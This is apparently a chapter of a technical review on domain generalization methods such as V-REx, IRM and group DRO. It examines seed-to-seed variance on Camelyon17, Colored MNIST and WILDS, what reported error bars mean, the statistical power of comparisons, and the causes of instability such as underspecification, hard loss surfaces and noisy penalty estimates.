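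| Images | Method | Response to patch | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in all domains | ERM | 1 | 0.215 ± 0.001 |
| Same in all domains | V-REx, $\beta=30{,}000$ | 0.006 ± 0.002 | 0.735 ± 0.002 |
| Different in each domain | ERM | 1 | 0.217 ± 0.002 |
| Different in each domain | V-REx, $\beta=1{,}000$ | 0.088 ± 0.008 | 0.545 ± 0.025 |

When the domains differ only in the patch, V-REx almost reaches the ceiling of 0.75. When each domain also has different images, V-REx removes over 90% of the response to the patch but scores only slightly above chance. When Wang and colleagues averaged out the patch, the network had an AUC of 0.961 against the unflipped labels, so it could still recognise the digits. They explain that the penalty also shrinks the differences in output between digits, so a small remaining response to the patch can still change the ranking. The setup with different images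 also has only a quarter as many training images per domain, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using different images.

Results also vary much more between seeds in the second version. Test AUC ranged from 0.505 to 0.637 over five V-REx runs on the same data, differing only in initial weights and batches. The standard errors correspond to standard deviations of about 0.056 in the second version and 0.005 in the first. These penalty weights come from a scan, so the results show what V-REx can reach, not what a practitioner without test data would choose. When each domain had different images, models trained with group DRO still responded substantially to the patch at every setting Wang and colleagues tried.

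## How much do results vary from run to run?

In the patch experiment, test AUC ranged from 0.505 to 0.637 over five V-REx runs, so a single run can make a method look much better or worse than it usually is. Researchers therefore train several times and report a mean with a ±. But the ± stands for different quantities in different papers, and for the same runs one of these can be several times larger than another.

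### What a reported ± means

Suppose a researcher trains a model with $n$ seeds and gets accuracies $a_1,\dots,a_n$ with mean $\bar a$. The standard deviation $s$ and the standard error are

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n(a_i-\bar a)^2},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

The standard deviation measures how far a typical run lands from the mean, and the standard error measures how precisely the runs determine that mean. Five runs with accuracies of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 have a standard deviation of 7.9 and a standard error of 3.5. Adding seeds shrinks the standard error but not the standard deviation. The standard error is therefore what you need when comparing the average performance of two methods, but if you will train and deploy only one model, you need the standard deviation.

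In their DomainBed test suite, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz train models with 20 random hyperparameter settings and keep the model with the best validation accuracy. They run this whole search three times, redrawing every random choice, and report the standard error over the three results. They wanted to rule out the possibility that one method beats another only because its search was luckier.

These error bars are small partly because each search keeps only the best of 20 models, which removes many poor runs if validation accuracy predicts test accuracy. If it did so perfectly and the accuracies were normally distributed, the best of 20 would vary about half as much as a single run. Averaging the headline figures over test domains also makes the error bars smaller. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, ERM's average has a standard error of 1.8 points.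 Eastwood and colleagues reprint the DomainBed results by location, where the standard errors range from 1.4 to 4.4 points. With three searches, a standard error of 4.4 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 7.6 points.

The variation between runs also depends on the rule used to select models. For group DRO on Colored MNIST, the DomainBed standard error is 0.1 when the validation data come from the training domains, but 3.7 when each training domain is used in turn as the validation domain.

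The main papers use these conventions:

| Results | Meaning of ± | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, WILDS | Standard deviation | Three or more runs |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, DomainBed | Standard error | Three complete searches |
| Krueger and colleagues, Colored MNIST | Not defined in the main text | Ten runs |
| Krueger and colleagues, Colored MNIST with covariate shift | Standard error | Three runs |
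| Eastwood and colleagues, Colored MNIST | Standard deviation | Ten seeds |

Krueger and colleagues also tested V-REx on four DomainBed datasets, averaging results over three training/validation splits. They copied the ERM and IRM rows from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, so the ± in those rows is a standard error.

On Colored MNIST, V-REx scored 68.7 ± 0.9 and IRM scored 66.9 ± 2.5, but the ± is not defined, and its meaning affects how likely the 1.8-point gap is to be chance. If the ± is a standard deviation over ten runs, the gap is about twice its standard error of 0.84 points. If the ± is already a standard error, the gap has a standard error of 2.7 points and could easily be chance.

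### Camelyon17

Some of the largest run-to-run variation in this literature is on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with an unseen test hospital. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, trained a DenseNet-121 image network with four methods and five seeds each. For V-REx they tried eight penalty weights from 0.5 to 1,000, and up to 10,000 steps of ordinary ERM training before switching on the penalty. They chose settings either on held-out images from the three training hospitals or on images from the validation hospital, which is new to the model. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations:

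| Method | Tuned on familiar hospitals | Tuned on a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 ± 9.8 | 70.2 ± 8.7 |
| V-REx | 69.1 ± 8.1 | 69.1 ± 13.2 |
| IRM | 68.6 ± 6.8 | 68.5 ± 6.2 |
| CLOvE | 71.7 ± 10.2 | 69.0 ± 12.1 |

CLOvE penalises a model whose confidence doesn't match its accuracy in each domain. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing scores 50%. An ERM run one standard deviation below the mean scores about 57%, barely better than guessing, and a run one standard deviation above the mean scores about 76%.

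ERM varied about as much as the other methods, although it has no penalty and ignores the hospital labels, so the variation can't come only from the penalties. Zhang and colleagues also froze the features of an ERM-trained network and trained only the last layer with IRM, V-REx or CLOvE, and the standard deviation stayed between 9.5 and 10.5 points.

The data don't show that V-REx is less stable than ERM, because five runs give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. The estimates are 13.2 points for V-REx and 8.7 for ERM. For normally distributed results, the 95% confidence interval extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, which gives 8 to 38 points for V-REx and 5 to 25 for ERM.

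Koh and colleagues ran group DRO on Camelyon17, which Zhang and colleagues did not. The standard deviation across runs was 7.3 points for group DRO and 6.4 for ERM, so group DRO was not noticeably steadier either.

### Steadier results on other datasets

Results on Colored MNIST usually vary much less. Eastwood and colleagues trained a small network with ten seeds per method, starting either from random weights or from 400 steps of ERM. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

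| Method | Random start | ERM start |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9 ± 1.5 | 27.9 ± 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 27.3 ± 0.9 | 29.0 ± 1.1 |
| IRM | 52.5 ± 2.4 | 69.7 ± 0.9 |
| V-REx | 55.2 ± 4.0 | 71.6 ± 0.5 |
| Quantile objective | 53.4 ± 1.7 | 71.4 ± 0.4 |
| ERM on grey-scale images | 72.1 ± 0.7 | – |

With the ERM start, V-REx beats group DRO by 42.6 points, and both standard deviations are about one point or less. A few seeds are enough to establish a gap that large, but ten are too few to distinguish V-REx from the quantile objective, since the two differ by only 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues left group DRO out of their own Colored MNIST experiments because, they wrote, it performs like V-REx, but the table contradicts this.

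Eastwood and colleagues got these small standard deviations after choosing each method's settings with validation data from the test domain, which favours settings that work there. Someone without such data could see more variation and lower accuracy. V-REx's results varied eight times as much from a random start as from an ERM start, so even on this dataset the spread depends on the starting point as well as the method.

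Variation between seeds also understates how much results differ between papers. With ten runs each, V-REx scored 68.7% in the original experiments, 69.3 ± 0.7% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and 71.6 ± 0.5% in Eastwood and colleagues'. The last two differ by 2.3 points, more than eight times the standard error of the difference. ERM scored 17.1%, 27.3% and 27.9% in the same three sets of experiments. The three groups tuned and trained their models differently, and running more seeds within one paper would not reveal the effect of those choices.

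Koh and colleagues measured how much ERM's results varied on WILDS, both inside and outside the training distribution. Earlier work had reported *underspecification*, where many models fit the training distribution equally well but behave differently outside it, so results should vary more outside. Over eight of the ten datasets, however, Koh and colleagues reported comparable average standard deviations of 2.6 points outside and 2.0 inside. The entries in their published table average to even closer values, about 2.2 and 2.1, counting a correlation of 0.06 as 6 points. They suggest that having several training domains, and a validation set from outside the training distribution, may have reduced the problem.

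Two of the eight datasets, Camelyon17 and PovertyMap (a task of estimating wealth from satellite images), account for most of the variation between runs. On each of the other six, the standard deviation is below 2 points both inside and outside the training distribution. Camelyon17 results vary unusually widely even inside the training distribution, where ERM scored 93.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Koh and colleagues used the validation hospital to tune the models and decide when to stop training, which may have added to the variation on the hospitals seen in training.

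They excluded two datasets from the averages. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, ERM's standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 for worst-group accuracy. On Amazon, a set of product reviews, it was 0.1 for average accuracy and 0.8 for accuracy at the 10th percentile of users. Koh and colleagues attribute the larger deviations to measuring performance on a smaller part of the data, which makes any result noisier.

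### Real differences or noise from the test set?

Two equally good models can score differently on a small test group just because they make their mistakes on different examples. Let $p$ be the average accuracy on a group of $n$ test examples. If a run's errors on different examples are independent, the standard deviation between equally good runs is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, this is 4.6 points for 100 examples and 0.46 points for 10,000. A spread well above this limit means the runs really differ on that test set, or that errors on different examples are correlated.

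Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, studied run-to-run variation in ordinary test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Mean accuracy was 94.42%, but some seeds exceeded 95%, with over 10% fewer errors than average. Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and found that seeds that did well on one half did no better than average on the other. Jordan concluded that nearly all the variation after long training is noise from the limited test set, although this does not hold for short training.

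*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that Jordan found a correlation of 3.1%. If this is the correlation $\rho$ between the two halves of the test set, real differences between runs account for a share $2\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the variance on the full test set. For $\rho=0.031$ this is 6%, so the standard deviation of the models' true accuracies would be about a quarter of the measured one.

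Longer training does not remove the variation between seeds. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds. Mean accuracy stopped rising after 25 epochs, and the gap between the best and worst seeds stayed constant from then on.

Other measurements show real differences between seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* measures the share of test inputs for which one can prove that no small change alters the prediction. This share had a standard deviation of 28.8 points over ten seeds, compared with 0.1 points for the ordinary accuracy of 50 ImageNet networks in Picard's study. Seeds that did well on one test set also tended to do well on another, with correlations of 96.3% and 45.5%. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs of language models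 was about twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

On Camelyon17, the formula gives a limit of 0.16 points for 85,054 test patches, far below the observed 8 to 13 points. But the patches come from ten slides, and a model that misclassifies one patch will often misclassify its neighbours. In the extreme case where a model gets each slide entirely right or entirely wrong, the limit rises to 14.5 points, the same as for ten examples. So the runs clearly differ on these ten slides, but a seed that does well on them might not do well on other slides from the same hospital. One could check this by splitting the slides into two sets of five and correlating the seeds' accuracies between the two sets, as Jordan did with images.

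Worst-group accuracy needs the same check when the worst group is small. The binomial standard deviations that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO reflect only the noise from the limited number of test examples in a group, not variation between training runs. A standard deviation over seeds does include that variation, but it misses any error from an unrepresentative test set because all the runs share the same one.

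### What five seeds can show

When tuned on familiar hospitals, V-REx beat ERM on Camelyon17 by 2.5 points. The standard error of this gap, with five seeds per method, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{9.8^2+8.1^2}{5}}\approx5.7$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +16 points, so V-REx could be much worse or much better than ERM. When tuned on a new hospital, V-REx scored 1.1 points lower than ERM, with a standard error of 7.1. Zhang and colleagues reported that the differences between the methods in this comparison were not significant.

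How many runs would it take to settle the matter? A common standard is 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level if the gap is real. For a true gap of $\delta$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the number of runs per method is roughly

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{\delta^2}=7.85\times\frac{9.8^2+8.1^2}{2.5^2}\approx203$$

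Detecting a real gap of 2.5 points with 80% power would take about 200 runs of each method, 40 times as many as in the experiment. The standard deviations used in this calculation are rough estimates, so the number needed could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 750. With five seeds per method, a real gap of 2.5 points would be statistically significant less than 10% of the time, and the gap would have to be about 18 points to reach 80% power.

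The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between methods. With the same standard deviations, detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 50 runs per method, and a gap of 10 points takes about 13. Fewer runs are also needed when results vary less. If both methods had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, the average for out-of-distribution results in WILDS, 17 runs of each would be enough to detect a gap of 2.5 points. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues got much smaller spreads by starting from richer features.

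Pairing the runs can also reduce the number needed. The V-REx runs began with ERM training, so a researcher could take one ERM-trained network, continue training it with each method and compare the two results. If the paired accuracies had a correlation of 0.9, about 25 pairs could replace 200 independent runs per method. This correlation can't be calculated from each method's mean and standard deviation, so papers would need to publish the result for every seed.

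### Claims about which method is better

Many papers compare single trained models, which is riskier still. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, studied this for medical imaging. They extended a method by Christodoulou and colleagues for estimating the probability that a claimed ranking of two models is the wrong way round. The earlier method considered only the noise from a limited test set. Sanchez and colleagues added the seed variance of each model, $\delta_A^2$ and $\delta_B^2$:

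$$\text{SE}^2=\text{SE}_{\text{test}}^2+\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2$$

A larger test set shrinks the first term but leaves the other two unchanged. In their simulations with a seed standard deviation of 1 point, a gap of about 1 point carried a high risk of a false claim whatever the size of the test set, and avoiding that risk took gaps of more than 3 points. For the same seed standard deviation, the formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt2\approx1.4$ points even with an unlimited test set, so a 1-point lead has about a 24% chance of pointing to the wrong method. For single runs on Camelyon17, with the ERM and V-REx standard deviations above, the lead must be about 21 points to bring that chance down to 5%.

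Sanchez and colleagues chose 1 point based on reproducibility studies with test sets of only 16 to 188 cases. By Jordan's argument, part of the variation in those studies is test-set noise, which the first term of the formula already includes. The simulations may therefore overstate the risk for large test sets, where Sanchez and colleagues also expect less overall variation. This objection is weaker when measured seed variation is far above 1 point, as on Camelyon17.

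More seeds cannot make up for having few test domains. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (Gupta and Sethi, 2026) compared ERM with five variants of a method that rescales a network's features during training. It used four datasets, four test domains per dataset and four seeds per test domain, or 384 runs in total. Each method therefore has 16 results per dataset, four for each test domain. Treating all 16 as independent would exaggerate the evidence, so Gupta and Sethi averaged over seeds first and used the test domains as the units of analysis.

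To compare methods over the whole suite, Gupta and Sethi averaged again and used the four datasets as units. The full rescaling method did worse than ERM on all four, by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and by 1.6 points on average. They tested this result against the assumption that each difference was equally likely to be positive or negative. Two of the $2^4=16$ possible sign combinations have all four signs the same, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. They therefore did not claim a difference, although a less cautious method, which assumes normally distributed differences, gave a 95% interval of −3.17 to −0.04 points. Their test can reach the usual 5% level only with at least six units, all with differences of the same sign.

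Showing that V-REx beats ERM on the Camelyon17 test hospital requires more seeds and preferably more slides. The standard split has only one test hospital, so even 200 runs per method would settle the question only for that hospital. More test hospitals would be needed to show that V-REx beats ERM on new hospitals in general.

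## Why can two runs of the same method end so differently?

On Camelyon17, ERM varied about as much between runs as V-REx and group DRO did, so some of the variation must come from neural network training in general. V-REx adds two causes of its own, a loss surface that is hard to descend and a penalty that is hard to estimate from small batches. Group DRO adds another, group weights that respond to noisy losses. Experiments support the roles of neural network training in general and of V-REx's loss surface. The effect of small batches on V-REx is inferred from a calculation, and the evidence on group DRO's weights is mostly indirect.

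### Underspecification

When many models fit the training distribution equally well, the random seed can determine which one a run produces. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) provided the founding evidence that this problem, called underspecification, matters in practice. They distinguish it from *structural* failure, in which a spurious feature improves predictions on the training distribution. The best model then has to use that feature, so every run should fail in the same way. With underspecification, a model that ignores the spurious feature would do just as well in training, but nothing in the data favours it, so different runs can fail in different ways.

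ERM fails on Colored MNIST because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. This is true in every run, so ERM's results should vary little, and Zhang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of only 0.4 points over ten runs.

In a simple epidemic model, parameters that fit the early data equally well can give very different forecasts. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of $b-1/D$, where $b$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case numbers therefore determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. But 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and only 4.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data and found that the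 forecast depended on the starting value of $D$.

They then looked for the same effect in large image classifiers. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, Big Transfer, 30 times, varying the seed and the way they set the initial weights of the new layer. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations:

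| Test images | ResNet-50 | Big Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet (unusual settings and angles) | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

ResNet-50's accuracy varied about 20 times as much between runs on pixelated images as on standard ones. Noise from a limited test set can't explain this, because with 50,000 images and 20% accuracy, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. A network's standard accuracy was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered images.

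The closest parallel to an unseen hospital is a test by D'Amour and colleagues on photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten networks that differed only in their initial weights, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test set, even after allowing for the smaller number of test images (287 against 3,712). A similar test on skin photographs gave weaker evidence. Accuracy on some skin types varied more than overall accuracy, but sampling noise could explain most of the difference.

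These experiments show that seeds matter, but a seed usually changes both the initial weights and the order of the data. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, describe a case where only the order differed. They fine-tuned pretrained networks to judge whether two objects in an image were the same. They trained a vision transformer on pairs of irregular outlines, then tested it on handwritten characters, textured shapes and photographs of objects. With most of the five seeds it scored nearly 100% on all three kinds of image, but with one seed it did much worse on all three. A ResNet-50 trained on handwritten characters showed similar variation, doing well with three seeds and poorly with two.

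Five seeds are enough to show that both outcomes occur, but not how often. One poor run in five is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. The mean and standard deviation are also poor summaries of such results. Four runs at 98% and one at 60% have a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 17 points, although no run scored close to 90%.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, a string was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((", where the two rules disagree. Most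 models fell into two clusters, one following the nesting rule and the other the counting rule. A few relied on the first bracket alone.

Models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed, but no one-layer model learned the nesting rule. The outcome was therefore not purely random, and the architecture can determine which rule a model learns when the data fit both.

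#### Where the variation arises on Camelyon17

Two experiments with frozen networks suggest that runs on Camelyon17 diverge while the network learns its features, and that fitting the last layer adds almost no variation. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) took one network that Koh and colleagues had trained, froze it, and retrained only a linear classifier on its features. Over six seeds, ERM scored 68.4% on the test hospital with a spread of 0.1 points. When Zhang and colleagues retrained only the last layer, the standard deviation stayed near 10 points, presumably because each seed had its own frozen network.

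The frozen features still allowed very different classifiers, including many good ones, but ERM found the same mediocre one each time. Teney and colleagues trained 12 classifiers at a time on these features, with a constraint that made each rely on different features. Accuracy on the training hospitals did not predict accuracy on the test hospital. The best of the 12 averaged 81.6% on the test hospital, but picking it required test labels.

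Underspecification therefore makes variation between runs possible but does not guarantee it, as another of their experiments shows more clearly. They built images from four tiles, each of which perfectly predicted the label in training. ERM relied on the easiest tile, a handwritten 0 or 1. Its accuracy was 99.8% when only that tile was informative and about 50%, no better than guessing, when only one of the other tiles was.

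Domain labels reduce underspecification only if the competing solutions have different risks in the training domains. Suppose a model could rely on either of two textures to predict tumour, with the same risk in all three training hospitals. Its V-REx penalty would be zero and its largest hospital risk would be the same with either texture, so neither V-REx nor group DRO would favour one over the other. This would explain why the two methods vary about as much as ERM on Camelyon17, but it is an inference. Confirming it would require identifying the features that good and bad runs rely on, which can't be done from accuracy figures.

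### A hard loss surface

V-REx can fail even when the training data favour the right solution, because training may not reach it. Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods on Colored MNIST, including V-REx, IRM and others that penalise mismatched gradients or overconfident outputs. Before applying each method, they trained the network with ERM for 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs. They tried five penalty weights and reported the best test accuracy at any point in training, which favours the methods.

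With no ERM pretraining, all nine methods failed at every penalty weight. Over ten runs, V-REx scored 53.1% and IRM 54.0%, compared with 50% for guessing and 72.1% for a network given no colour information. Pretraining helped, but the best number of pretraining epochs differed between methods, and too many could lower the score by more than 20 points.

In a second experiment, they first trained a network on images without colour, so that it learned the right solution of using only shape. They then continued training on the coloured images with the largest penalty weight in their search. For all six methods they report, including V-REx, test accuracy moved away from its starting value as the network began to use colour.

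Zhang and colleagues suggest that some wrong solutions also satisfy the methods' constraints, or that the penalties are too weak. For V-REx, a low penalty weight alone is unlikely to be the problem. With penalty weight $\beta$, the best model in the idealised version of Colored MNIST follows colour on a fraction $40/\beta$ of the images where colour and shape disagree. That is 0.04% at $\beta=100{,}000$, the largest weight in the search. Memorisation is a more likely cause, because it shrinks the penalty whatever features the network uses, but the experiment did not test this.

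#### What the landscape plots show

To show why these methods are hard to optimise, Zhang and colleagues plotted the penalties for TwoBits, a miniature version of Colored MNIST devised by Kamath and colleagues. The label and the two inputs are each +1 or −1. The first input, $X_1$, represents shape and disagrees with the label 10% of the time in both training domains. The second, $X_2$, represents colour and disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one domain and 30% in the other.

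A model has to output a number for each of the four possible inputs. If reversing both inputs always reverses the sign of the output, two numbers describe the whole model: its output $a$ for $X_1=X_2=1$, and its output $b$ for $X_1=1$, $X_2=-1$. Every model is then a point on a map with axes $a$ and $b$, and shading shows the size of the penalty at each point. With squared error, the V-REx penalty works out as

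$$\mathrm{Var}(R_1,R_2)=(a-b)^2\,\big[0.2-0.08(a+b)\big]^2$$

Three points on the map matter:

| Model | $a$ | $b$ | V-REx penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with small random weights | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| ERM solution, using both inputs | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.0028 |
| Invariant solution, using only $X_1$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The penalty is zero wherever $a=b$, including at the starting point, where the model has learned nothing. A low penalty therefore doesn't distinguish a useless model from the invariant one. The ordinary loss does distinguish them, but at the start its gradient is seven times as large in $a$ as in $b$, so following it moves the model away from the line $a=b$.

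A large penalty weight turns that line into the floor of a narrow ravine. At $\beta=10{,}000$, the surface near the starting point curves about 800 times as sharply across the ravine as along it. The steep walls force gradient descent to take small steps, so it moves slowly along the floor.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of training from random weights to the low penalty near the origin. For V-REx, the formula only partly supports this. The floor of the ravine runs downhill from the origin to the invariant solution, and the penalty also falls steadily along a straight line from the ERM solution to the invariant one. Gradient descent run for long enough would therefore succeed in TwoBits from either starting point. A real network can't adjust $a$ and $b$ separately, because changing one weight alters its output on many images at once, so its path to the invariant solution may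 be much worse.

#### Conflicting goals

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, attribute the sensitivity to settings to a conflict between the average loss and the penalty. A step that lowers one often raises the other, and the penalty weight determines how much extra loss is accepted for a given drop in the penalty. But no weight can reach some compromises. Suppose three models have average losses of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50, and penalties of 1.0, 0.6 and 0. No model beats another on both loss and penalty, yet the middle one never has the lowest total of loss plus weighted penalty. As the weight passes 0.2, the best choice jumps from the first model to the third.

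Such a jump could make nearly identical runs end very differently. V-REx has no such jump in the idealised Colored MNIST problem, where reliance on colour declines smoothly as $\beta$ grows. Chen and colleagues do demonstrate sensitivity, but for the practical version of IRM on a modified Colored MNIST, where good results depended on searching over both the penalty weight and the number of pretraining epochs.

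On Camelyon17, Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy changed erratically with the penalty weight after ERM pretraining. Seed variation alone could produce much of this pattern. If the standard deviation across seeds is 10 points, the average of five runs has a standard error of 4.5 points, so neighbouring penalty weights would often give quite different results by chance.

These experiments all varied the settings, so explaining differences between seeds requires a further assumption. Networks with different seeds may learn at different speeds, so after 100 epochs of ERM one may be ready for the penalty while another has already started to memorise. Eastwood and colleagues' results fit this account, since V-REx's results varied eight times as much when training started from random weights as when it started with ERM. But they did not measure how far each network had progressed when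 the penalty began.

### Noisy estimates of the V-REx penalty

Training usually estimates each domain's risk from a small batch of examples. Noise in these estimates makes the risks look more different than they are, which inflates the V-REx penalty. A short calculation gives the size of this effect, but the result is not a published finding.

Let the estimated risk in domain $e$ be $\hat R_e=R_e+\varepsilon_e$. The errors $\varepsilon_e$ are independent between domains, with mean zero and variance $v_e$. For a batch of $n$ examples from the domain, $v_e=s_e^2/n$, where $s_e^2$ is the variance of the loss from one example to the next. The variance of the estimated risks is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean, so its expected value is

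$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)\big]=\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m(R_e^2+v_e)-\Big(\bar R^2+\frac1{m^2}\sum_{e=1}^mv_e\Big)=\mathrm{Var}(R)+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\bar v$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the $v_e$. The noise therefore adds $(1-1/m)$ times the average sampling variance, and this doesn't cancel out over many batches. Even two domains with equal true risks have estimates that differ, and the penalty squares the difference.

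The Colored MNIST example shows what this does to the choice between colour and shape. With error rates as risks, a model with error rate $r$ has $s^2=r(1-r)$. The average over the two training domains is 0.125 for the colour predictor and 0.1875 for the shape predictor. Shape therefore gets the larger noise term, which offsets part of its advantage:

| Examples per domain | Expected penalty, colour | Expected penalty, shape | $\beta$ above which shape wins |
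|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling noise | 0.00250 | 0 | 80 |
| 512 | 0.00262 | 0.00018 | 82 |
| 128 | 0.00299 | 0.00073 | 89 |
| 32 | 0.00445 | 0.00293 | 131 |
| 16 | 0.00641 | 0.00586 | 366 |
| 12 | 0.00771 | 0.00781 | none |

With 32 examples per domain, the required $\beta$ rises from 80 to about 131. With 12 or fewer, no penalty weight makes shape the better choice.

Raising $\beta$ does not remove the problem, because $\beta$ also multiplies the noise term. If the model can follow colour on some images and shape on others, then with 32 examples per domain its reliance on colour approaches 17% as $\beta$ grows, and its error in the test domain approaches 36%. Without noise, they approach 0% and 25%.

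These numbers depend on the loss function. With the log loss, a confident model's losses vary more. If the colour predictor is 85% confident and the shape predictor 75%, noise from batches of 32 lowers the required $\beta$ from about 37 to 28. But a network can reduce its confidence, which makes its losses vary less and the noise term smaller. For a model that adds a score for shape and a score for colour, a large $\beta$ makes both scores small, with the colour score about 92% of the shape score. With 27 or fewer examples per domain, the colour score is larger, so the model follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree.

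This bias affects all seeds alike, so differences between seeds would have to come from random fluctuations around it, which are also large. For example, the shape predictor has equal true risks in both domains, so each domain should get a gradient weight of 1. But at $\beta=80$ with 32 examples per domain, a single extra error in one batch changes the weights to 2.25 and −0.25. The two batches contain different numbers of errors about 88% of the time, and each time training raises the loss in whichever domain happened to have fewer errors.

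The patch experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this calculation. V-REx did much better, and varied less, when all four domains contained the same digit images. Sharing the images would make the noise from the choice of images similar in every domain, so it would largely cancel in the variance between domains. The larger number of images per domain may also have helped.

Small batches can't explain the Colored MNIST failures described in the previous part, because Zhang and colleagues used all the training data at every step for every method except CLOvE. Batch size could matter on Camelyon17, where each batch had 32 patches in total, but ERM, which has no penalty to estimate, varied about as much there.

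### Feedback in group DRO's weights

Group DRO avoids this bias because it doesn't square the differences between risks. However, its group weights depend exponentially on the summed losses, so random variation from sampling accumulates in them.

Suppose two groups are equally hard, individual losses have a standard deviation of 1, and the algorithm has drawn 1,000 examples from each group. The difference between the groups' summed losses then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2000}\approx45$. A chance difference of that size multiplies the ratio of the groups' weights by about 1.6 when $\eta_q=0.01$ and by about 87 when $\eta_q=0.1$.

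These figures probably overstate the effect, because a group with too much weight gets larger gradient steps, which reduce its loss and eventually its weight. But by the time this correction happens, the model may have moved towards a different solution.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents a simplified version of group DRO that trains only on the group with the largest loss. This version would be even more sensitive, because if two groups are almost tied, a tiny error in either loss moves the entire gradient from one group to the other.

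A group's average loss is noisier when the group is small. In Waterbirds, a single image with a loss of 5 adds 0.089 to the average loss of the 56 waterbirds on land, but only 0.0014 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. If the image's loss stayed that high for 1,000 updates at $\eta_q=0.01$, it would multiply the small group's weight by 2.4 relative to a group without such an image, but the large group's by only 1.01. The weight of a whole group can therefore depend on when a run happens to memorise one difficult image.

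The sampling method matters too. If batches of 128 followed the natural proportions of Waterbirds, they would contain an average of 1.5 waterbirds on land, and 22% of batches would contain none. Sampling the groups equally, as the standard algorithm requires, raises the average to 32. But these are drawn repeatedly from the same 56 images, which gives the model more opportunity to memorise them.

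In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) say that one weakness of group DRO is that batches may contain few examples of some groups. They fine-tuned language models to label messages between patients and clinicians, where the most common type had 930 labels and the rarest had 26. On the three smaller Llama models, standard group DRO lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for the main labels by an average of 1.9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Their method, which smooths the group losses, raised it. But the method also changes how the group weights respond to those losses and limits how large the weights can get, so the result does not show that noise caused the decline.

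The most direct evidence on feedback is a small experiment in *Focus on the Common Good* (2021). It used three training groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, and 20% of the labels in the first group were wrong. The model was too simple to memorise the errors, so the first group always had the highest loss, and group DRO ended up training on that group alone. Over six runs, the variance of the learned parameters was 1.88, compared with 0.32 for a method that also accounts for how training on one group affects the others.

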